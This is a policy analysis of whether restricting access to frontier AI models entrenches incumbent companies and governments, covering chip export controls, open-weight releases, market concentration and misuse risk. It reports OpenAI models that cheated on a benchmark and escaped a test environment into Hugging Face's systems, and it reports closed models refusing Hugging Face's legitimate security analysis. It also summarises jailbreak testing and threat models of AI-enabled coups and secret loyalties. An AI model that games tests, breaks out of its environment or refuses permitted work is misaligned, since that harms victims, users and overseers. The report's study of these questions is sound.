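# Does Restricting Access to Frontier AI Concentrate Power? The Evidence from Encryption Controls, the Gain-of-Function Pause and Open-Weight Models

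## What is being restricted, and what would count as concentrating power?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models at great expense and decide who may use them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts how OpenAI limited access as early as 2019, releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages so that people had time to assess each version. Governments have since begun restricting access too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

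An access restriction is any rule, public or private, that limits who may use, hold or build a capable model. Critics say that such rules entrench the power of a few companies and governments. Defenders answer that wide release gives criminals and hostile states dangerous capabilities. People argued in much the same way about US export controls on encryption in the 1990s and the US government's 2014 pause in funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or enhanced properties, in this case greater transmissibility or virulence. Encryption, virus research and AI are all dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so limiting the harm also limits the benefit. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps owners fix them and helps intruders break in.

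### Weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its output. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Once training is finished, the weights cost almost nothing to copy.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service. Some closed models are available to no outsider, some only through a chat application, and some to customers' own programs. A few developers also let customers adjust a model with their own data. Developers of open-weight models usually keep back the training code and data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,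 2025) therefore avoids calling these models "open source", since nobody could rebuild one from scratch. A licence may forbid certain uses, but developers struggle to enforce it. The paper cites the alleged military use in China of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer of a closed model controls all of them. When someone downloads an open-weight model, they get only the safeguards trained into its weights, and further training can remove those. Removing harmful material from the training data is a partial remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that it protects a model against malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

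### Where a limit can fall

A government or company can intervene at several points between the factory that makes the chips and the person who types a question.

| Point of restriction | What the limit does | Who decides | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Denies some buyers the hardware for training and running models | Governments | Yes, by a new rule, but delivered chips stay delivered |
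| Training | Stops or slows the making of a capable model | Mainly the developer; governments indirectly, through chips | Yes, at the price of lost time |
| Weights | Keeps the trained model on the developer's machines | Mainly the developer | Withholding is reversible; release is not |
| Use of a hosted model | Admits some users and turns others away | The developer, and the US government since June 2026 | Yes, at any time |
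| Particular capabilities | Blocks or removes, say, help with cyberattacks or virology | The developer; US agencies define a threshold for cyber | Easily for a filter, less so for knowledge the model never acquired |

Governments restrict chips through export controls, which require a licence to send an item to foreign persons or give them access to it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the US licence requirement of November 2023 still covered companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, including China, wherever their subsidiaries operate. In January 2026, the US government published conditions that allow some exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers for unauthorised remote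 access. Screening is required because a developer can rent a chip over the internet without importing it.

Controlling chips gives partial control over training. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than the United States unless it obtains American chips. He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer build a more capable model with the chips it has. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on both chips and distillation.

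Weights are the one point where releasing too early is much harder to correct than withholding too long, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest for this reason, and calls for tests that include deliberately retraining the model for harm. Theft could have the same effect as publication, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

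Rules about model weights can disappear quickly, unlike the weights themselves. In January 2025 the US government extended export controls to model weights as well as chips. It began to withdraw the rule on May 13, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Developers have the finest control over a model when they host it, because they can see each account and close it. Several companies now run vetted access schemes, which give a more capable or less guarded model only to approved organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both serve people who defend computer systems. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to volunteer early access for the government, for up to 30 days before a model's release, according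 to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide how strong a model's cyber abilities must be before the scheme covers it, and the threshold is classified, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export-control powers to issue the compulsory directive on Mythos and Fable.

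Limits on a single capability should cause the least collateral damage, because the rest of the model stays available. A hosted model's developer can enforce them with filters and refusals. In published weights, the limits have to withstand tampering, and the Singapore researchers still list reliable ways to make a model "unlearn" something dangerous as work to be done.

### Market power, political power and power between states

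Concentration of power means a shift of market, political or military advantage to fewer actors, or to actors who answer to fewer people. People who worry about it often mean different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits in a single category. In that category, one anonymous expert pointed to the weight of ten companies in the S&P 500, while another comment concerned poor countries' dependence on rich ones. An export ban could reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

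Market power is the ability to raise prices or keep rivals out. Economists often begin assessing it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A market of four equal firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for each layer of the industry. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and cloud computing scores 1,410. Both are below 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Publishing a model's weights does not reduce concentration further up the supply chain, where scores are far higher: 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and 10,000 for leading-edge lithography, since one company makes all the machines.

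The low score for models deserves some caution because it measures which models people use. It would barely change if one company alone held the most capable system and let few people use it. A high score doesn't prove market power either, as Akimitsu acknowledges, because efficient firms also win customers. A better sign of market power is the price of a fixed level of capability. If that price stops falling after a restriction while the cost of supplying it keeps falling, sellers have gained power over buyers.

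Political power concerns who makes decisions and whom they answer to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could use its internal models to gain intelligence and cyberweapon capabilities that only states have had, without the checks that democracies place on states. Officials can also escape scrutiny. An observable sign of accountability is whether someone refused access can read the criteria and appeal. RUSI's analysis contrasts the American threshold, which outsiders cannot see, with the published statutory powers of the EU's AI Office to request documents and evaluate models. Both governments can inspect models, but only the European arrangement gives companies and courts a text they can cite in a dispute.

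A government has power over another country when it can cut off AI users there and those users have no adequate substitute. The suspension of Mythos and Fable showed that a government can cut off foreign users, but it is less clear that those users lack an adequate substitute. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries which fear a cut-off may turn to Chinese models, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A government that often cuts off access may therefore lose leverage.

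A single restriction can increase one of these kinds of power while reducing another. When Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable for all customers to comply with the June directive, the US government showed its control over the company as the company lost business. Anyone claiming that a restriction "concentrated power" therefore needs to specify which kind of power and who holds it.

### Two hypotheses

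The critics' testable claim is that restriction entrenches incumbents, the companies already established at the frontier when a restriction begins. It leaves them with a larger share of the market, higher prices or fewer new rivals than they would otherwise have had. The claim fails if newcomers reach the same capabilities as fast as before, or if customers move away from the restricted models and the incumbents lose market share.

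Its best-known recent statement is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. The signatories warn that reliance on a few closed models weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Many of them profit from wide release. Nvidia sells the chips on which downloaded models run, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that build on them. But Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, also signed, so the signatories do not all share the same commercial interests.

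Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the company was accused of wanting to shield its closed models from competition, and that Amodei rejected the accusation. In his own statement, he opposed a ban on American firms using Chinese open-weight models, but granted that it would protect US AI companies from competition. The CEO of a leading incumbent therefore concedes much of the critics' case about that particular restriction.

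Supporters of restriction claim that diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to others, raises the risk of misuse. Testing this claim requires measuring marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Existing tools already allow a good deal of harm. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a commercially available model and its own software around it. The claim fails if people who attempt harm with a newly released model do no better than they would have without it, or if release helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

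The letter's signatories expect defenders to benefit, though they concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, at least in biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Neither side has settled the question, and the answer may well differ between software and pathogens. The measure can also mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If a new model passes whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

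Both hypotheses can be true at once, because a single rule can give fewer people an advantage and also reduce the harm people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe would follow.

Testing either claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the restriction. Akimitsu, citing earlier economic work, notes that economies of scale in computing, data and talent already push the market for large models towards fewer firms. Suppose the index for frontier models rose from 1,150 to 1,500 in the two years after a new rule. If it would have reached 1,450 anyway, the rule accounts for 50 points of the rise, not 350. Misuse requires the same comparison, because attacks may increase after a release as a result of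 closed models improving in the same months. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, the usual substitute is a country, company or capability that the rule did not reach. The strength of the evidence depends on how good that substitute is.

### Six questions for each case

Export licences, a funding pause and a company's list of approved customers are very different instruments. The same questions make them comparable.

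1. Did the restriction contain the technology? What matters is whether the people it was meant to exclude went without, or got an equivalent elsewhere.
2. For how long? Delay has value mainly as a preparation window, the time defenders have between learning of a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. A year in which nobody prepares is worth little.
3. Who bore the cost? This includes researchers, small firms and foreign users who never intended any harm.
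4. Who gained, and had they lobbied for the restriction? A gain does not prove a motive, but it is a reason to check the gainer's evidence with more care.
5. Who decided, on what published grounds, and could anyone appeal?
6. How did it end? A government may repeal a rule because the danger has passed, because the costs have grown too high, or because the technology has spread so far that the rule no longer restrains anyone.

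## How could restricting access entrench the companies and governments that already lead?

In July 2026 the release of a Chinese model led AI companies to argue openly about whether restricting access entrenches the leaders. On July 16 the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Stout (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that within a week the White House science adviser had accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury Secretary had threatened sanctions. Press reports suggested that officials might also stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

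### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The industry responded with an open letter on July 24. Nvidia and Microsoft led it, and only 25 of the eventual signatories had signed it at the start, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The signatories argue that when many organisations can build on an advanced model, competition increases among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, and that customers who can run a model themselves are harder to lock in. The text that Microsoft published describes closed models as "single points of failure" and defends distillation as an ordinary technique, though it accepts legal action against unlawful copying.

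Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from wide release because it sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon gain because they rent out the computers on which many customers would run a downloaded model. Start-ups have the most to lose, and the director of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 of them, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

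Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but added their names over the following weekend. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI could have signed without changing its mind, because the letter asks governments to avoid premature restrictions but doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything. A company that sells closed models could sign it and keep them closed. Google and OpenAI also publish some smaller open-weight models.

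Amodei replied on July 27, in a statement on Anthropic's website, that the company had never sought a ban. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States. He thinks openness is irrelevant to that risk, since the most dangerous model might go secretly to the Chinese military. His second worry is misuse by criminals and terrorists. He asks for tighter limits on chips and distillation, and for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

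Critics thought Amodei was asking for what amounted to a ban. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, says so outright. Mike Masnick, on the technology-policy blog Techdirt (2026), argues more precisely that if tests catch dangerous capabilities wherever they came from, action on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hampers cheaper rivals. This is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't answer Amodei's first worry, because a state training a model for its own army would be unlikely to submit it for testing. Still, action on distillation would hurt commercial rivals whatever its purpose, since many of the companies accused of distilling also publish cheap open-weight models.

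Stout would make the company that owns a copied model responsible for preventing the copying. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can see the payments, accounts and query patterns long before a regulator can. Stout argues that restricting open-weight models instead shields incumbents from the consequences of their own weak security.

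### Fixed compliance costs

Masnick also objects to mandatory testing, the least controversial of Amodei's measures. He fears it will become a box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. A cost that is the same for every company takes up a smaller share of a larger company's revenue.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule obliges each developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and security.

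| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Cost if the rule covers everyone | $20 million, or 0.04% of revenue | $20 million, or 20% of revenue |
| Cost if small developers are exempt | $20 million, or 0.04% of revenue | Nothing |

As a share of revenue, the rule costs the small developer 500 times as much as the large one. If the small developer's profit is normally 15% of revenue, the rule turns a $15 million profit into a $5 million loss. The large developer would barely notice the cost, and might welcome a rule that drives out a competitor. Exempting small developers removes this disadvantage, but if the exemption ended at $500 million in revenue, a company that grew just past that limit would suddenly face a cost of 4% of its revenue.

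The effect on competition depends largely on how the exemption is defined. The industry proposals that Amodei praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. A company with $100 million in revenue and a frontier model would still pay the full $20 million. Incumbents have reason to fear this kind of newcomer, but its model could be as dangerous as theirs, which is the reason to test it. A developer that gives its weights away would also be unable to recover the cost by charging more for downloads.

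Nobody in this dispute has published a figure for what such testing would cost, so the real burden might be much higher or lower than in the example. Leading companies have nevertheless been asking for more testing. Axios reported in July that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent testing every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI preferred a version without them. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) reports that on September 12 Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours.

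Gold accepts that Amodei is sincere and proposes a different law, under which any model offered to the public must come with open weights. This would burden the incumbents far more than evaluators would. Gold's business is building AI infrastructure, so he might gain from such a law. Still, the comparison shows why a company's support for being regulated is weak evidence of its motives when the regulation would burden it little.

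### Losing the cheap alternative

Restrictions could also raise prices without driving any American developer out of business. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson draws on the economics of contestable markets, which holds that even a few dominant sellers restrain their prices when customers could go elsewhere. This threat can hold prices down even if few customers ever leave. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines, since dozens of companies host these models, generally for less than a tenth of the frontier price per token (a word or fragment of a word). He expects that if the leading companies raised prices fivefold overnight, a great many customers would leave, especially those with undemanding work.

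Open-weight models are much cheaper for some users. One developer quoted in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models.

Usage figures come mostly from companies with a stake in the result. Vercel and OpenRouter run gateways, services that pass customers' requests to many developers' models, and both profit when customers use a variety of them. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports Vercel's figures for August. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) runs to late November. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures,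 looks at businesses more broadly.

| Data | Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, enterprises | Year to autumn | 19% | 4% | Investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter |
| Vercel, gateway | July | 36% | 8.6% | Sells access to many models; signed the July letter |
| Kitson, on Vercel's gateway | August | 56% | 14% | As above |
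| OpenRouter, gateway | Late November | 78% | Just over a quarter | Sells access to many models |

Gateways attract customers who like to switch models, so gateway data probably overstate the use of open-weight models across the economy. Still, in all the figures, open-weight models account for a much larger share of usage than of spending.

If all the open-weight traffic on Vercel's gateway in August had moved to closed models at their average price, customers' total bill would have nearly doubled. Closed models accounted for 86% of the spending but 44% of the tokens, so the average closed token cost about 1.95 times the overall average (86 ÷ 44). The near-doubling is an upper bound, because customers could have chosen cheap closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, which cost about a sixth of the gateway's average price in July.

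It is harder to show that open-weight models have made incumbents charge less. The average price on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July because customers moved to cheaper models. If they had kept to June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. The ratio of Anthropic's average token price to everyone else's rose from 3.4 to 4.4.

Other evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. This is weak evidence that buyers care little about price, because the study compared models of very different quality and did not observe one seller changing its prices. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on a single marketplace where the share of open-weight models changed with their price and capability relative to closed models, as would be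 expected if the two compete.

The most useful evidence for the critics is that spending on open-weight models rose sharply when better ones arrived. From April to June, open-weight models received less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway. Customers then made heavy use of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the latter from the Chinese company Z.ai, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, and the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in a month. Vercel describes the two as the first open-weight models to run a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do. A ban in July 2026 would therefore have removed these competitors just as they began to win well-paid work.

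Price pressure can also fade without government action. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that DeepSeek raised its price for output between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August, the first such increase by an open-weight developer. Alderson adds that several developers have tightened their licences or stopped publishing their best models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source and signed the July letter, also estimates that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Buyers of that older level of capability have clearly not lost out, but the estimate does not cover prices at the current frontier, where incumbents have the fewest rivals.

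### Would the cost of computing concentrate the industry anyway?

Defenders of restriction can reasonably object that if only a handful of companies can pay to build frontier models, the industry will concentrate whatever governments decide about access. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the all-in cost of a new frontier model now reaches into the billions of dollars.

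Menlo's figures support the objection. Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Those three shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index at 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier and far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. (The previous section's much lower figure, about 1,150, measured use of frontier models.) Concentration rose in a year when anyone could download capable open-weight models. Restrictions on models can hardly explain the rise, since the most drastic one, in June, took Anthropic's own best products off the market. Menlo profits from Anthropic's success, but Vercel, which was on the other side of the July dispute, also reports a high share for Anthropic, at more than 60% of spending.

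The objection is weaker for companies that build on someone else's model. The hypothetical $20 million would add 2% to the cost of entry for a developer spending $1 billion on a training run, but it would multiply the cost by eleven for a start-up that adapts an open-weight model for $2 million. A ban on open weights would hurt the start-up even more, because there would be no model for it to adapt. Access rules therefore have much more influence over who can build a business on a frontier model than over who can train one, which depends largely on computing costs.

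Policy also partly determines how much computing a newcomer needs. If distillation saves as much computing as Amodei believes, a successful crackdown on it would make catching up more expensive, though national security may justify that.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, makes the opposite complaint, that open-weight models discourage investment at the frontier. Stout answers that free substitutes are no great threat if customers still pay for the best models, and that if customers stop paying, the premium was not worth it. But a company that copies a rival's work can take part of the return without sharing the cost, so investment could suffer even while customers value the best models. There was little sign of this in 2026, however. Menlo estimates that each dollar spent on developing models brought in $1.70 of revenue.

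Konwinski, who co-founded two signatories of the July letter, Databricks and Perplexity, accepts that openness cannot overcome the cost of computing. He wants public and philanthropic money for a research commons where scientists from many universities and companies could work with frontier-scale computers, but he concedes that even this would not match the budgets of the largest companies. Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers also found that the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which 27% named.

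### Chosen partners and the gatekeeper's discretion

Once a model exists, its developer decides who may use it, whatever chips cost. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic first offered Mythos to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. A bank in such a scheme can find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have a comparable tool, while a smaller bank outside it has to wait. The smaller bank benefits from repairs to shared software, but not from the repairs the larger bank makes to its own systems or the experience its staff gain.

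Unless some users get a model early, however, attackers will receive it on the same day as everyone else. Companies whose software and services reach millions of people are a reasonable choice to go first. The Stimson Center, which opposes access restrictions as a long-term policy, grants that a temporary one may have been right for a model as new as Mythos. A single head start of a few months is unlikely to entrench anyone, but if the same partners get every new model first, they will always have a head start.

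Konwinski calls the result a "permissioned frontier", in which a few private companies decide who may do advanced work. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Fable with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model and told the user. When a request looked like distillation, however, the user got the weaker answer without notice. Researchers protested, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Secrecy has some practical use, since a distiller who knows that a filter has caught him can try another approach. But the only safeguard Anthropic hid was the one that also protected its business. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, and reversing it did not change that.

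Gatekeepers also misjudge whom to trust. In July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial closed models, the models refused on security grounds, Axios reported, so the company used open-weight models on its own machines. Vetted access should prevent such refusals, provided the victim obtained approval before the attack.

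Competition limits this discretion somewhat, because a customer whom one company refuses can try another, though this did not help Hugging Face. Competition helps only as long as several companies offer similar capabilities and set different restrictions.

### A few companies for a government to press

If a country depends on a few closed models, officials can influence how people use AI by pressuring only a few companies. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In June, after Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw, the government imposed the export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline for nearly three weeks. The Stimson Center warns that the government can use such tools to discipline companies that displease it as well as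 to reduce risk. These events do not prove that the government was disciplining Anthropic, since officials with a genuine security concern might have taken the same steps.

Published weights are much harder to use as leverage. Stout notes that putting a developer on the US trade blacklist restricts what others may export to it but does not stop an American from downloading its model. The export rules generally do not cover freely published software.

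Governments can easily reach closed providers, which also makes lawful regulation practical. Stout opposes bans but wants governments to concentrate on the companies that host models, because those companies can detect and stop abuse most easily. A court or legislature can supervise three companies more easily than three thousand, and an official can also bully them more easily. Open-weight developers face political pressure too, because they need chips and the leading ones answer to the Chinese government.

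The Stimson Center also argues that controlling access takes money and attention away from strengthening computer systems against attack. It cites the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut is hard to reconcile with official alarm about Mythos, but it is weaker evidence that restriction takes resources from defence, since the government could have restricted the model and funded the agency.

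### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

The most serious version of the entrenchment argument concerns coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers associated with Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone trying to seize a state has long needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to help. Advanced AI weakens this check if it can do their work.

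They describe three ways a small group might exploit that. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others later install, for instance in military robots. Or a few people in a company or government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and use them to accumulate power until they could take over. If a country's army relied on autonomous weapons, such a group might disable some and take control of others, and no one else would have a comparable system to detect or resist the attack.

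Wide release is an uncertain protection. It would give the same abilities to plotters outside the government, who might then need fewer accomplices. It also wouldn't make everyone equal, because a group with a hundred times the computing power can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse and audit models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Their case does not rest on publishing weights, and vetted access could satisfy some of their recommendations if the approved users included legislative auditors and rival companies as well as commercial partners.

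The argument also rests on forecasts, since nobody has attempted a coup of this kind and its likelihood depends on how completely AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. If the forecasts are right, the important gap is between the models insiders use and those available to the people who are supposed to keep the insiders in check. The US scheme of voluntary early access narrows this gap for federal agencies, whose senior officials are among the possible plotters. For everyone else, a rule that delays public release without limiting internal use means insiders have the strongest model to themselves for longer.

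## How much does wide release add to the risk of misuse?

Supporters of restriction think these drawbacks are worth accepting because a published model also reaches people who want to do harm. Testers have largely confirmed that publishing a model's weights removes protections that a hosted service keeps. It is much harder to establish whether publication leads to more harm than would have happened anyway, and the answer probably differs between software and biology.

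### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, close accounts, repair bypassed safeguards or withdraw the model. This loss matters most when a danger is discovered late. If testers find after six months that a hosted model can help with an attack, its developer can start blocking those requests the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can only fix the problem in its next model. Yet users value this permanence because, as AISI notes, they can depend on a model that no provider can change or retire. They can also run it without sending data back to its developer. A developer that kept the power to withdraw a model from criminals could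 not guarantee other users permanent access.

Some developers of open-weight models have also done little to make them refuse harmful requests. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks and was only a few months behind leading closed models in ability. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI judged the model potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that anyone running it on their own machines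 can get around the safeguards.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and used the time to strengthen its controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested those controls for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* and found that simple techniques still got past them 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from the comparison, but GLM-5.3 also refused no requests from researchers at Epoch AI, who sell no rival model.

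Closed models are not secure against misuse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both proved vulnerable to universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of them. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. Refusals alone therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker. Hosting the model helps because the company may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

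### Added to what?

If every attack does equal damage, the marginal risk of a release is the number of successful attacks with it minus the number without it. That difference depends heavily on what attackers would otherwise have used. In an invented example, 200 people a year attempt a certain attack, and 12 of them (6%) would succeed with a newly released open-weight model.

| What attackers would otherwise use | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Marginal risk |
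|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 2 | 12 | 10 a year |
| Older open-weight models as well | 6 | 12 | 6 a year |
| Closed models too, despite their safeguards | 8 | 12 | 4 a year |

The right baseline for measuring the added risk is the best tools that attackers could already use on the day of release, allowing for refusals and account closures. Search engines alone are now a poor baseline because attackers have better tools. Adding only older open-weight models leaves out closed models, which people also misuse.

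Marginal risk therefore depends partly on other companies' safeguards. If closed developers blocked misuse completely, the 8 successful attacks would fall to 6, and the same release would add 6 instead of 4. Better safeguards on closed models reduce harm overall, but they also give attackers more reason to want an open-weight model.

More people may also attempt attacks, since a downloaded model is cheap and nobody can ban its users. If there were 300 attempts instead of 200, 18 would succeed, and the release would add 10 successful attacks rather than 4. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that a task cost $12.50 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability. Such low prices could plausibly attract more attackers, but AISI did not study that.

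The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should restrict open models only when they have confident evidence of a risk that they cannot reduce by less burdensome means. It also claims that even the best models of the time gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That view was defensible in August 2025, but researchers have since tested several, though not all, of the steps between release and harm.

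| Step | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model has a dangerous ability | Measured | Measured on written tasks |
| Its safeguards do not prevent misuse | Measured | Measured |
| People achieve more with it than with their existing tools | Assumed, from tests in which the model works alone | Measured for closed models of 2025, against the internet |
| More people attempt harm | Assumed | Assumed |
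| Defenders fail to make up the difference | Assumed, though the speed of some fixes is known | Assumed |

### Attacks on software

The most reassuring test concerned Kimi K3, the model that set off the July dispute. American and British government institutes gave it 41 tasks that required exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. On this measure, publishing K3 gave attackers little they did not already have.

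GLM-5.3 appeared a month later and was considerably more capable. Epoch AI tested it on a known weakness in how developers distribute software. When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, the fix is often visible in the public code before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can use it to work out what is wrong with the version users still have. Few attackers had the time and expertise to exploit this gap.

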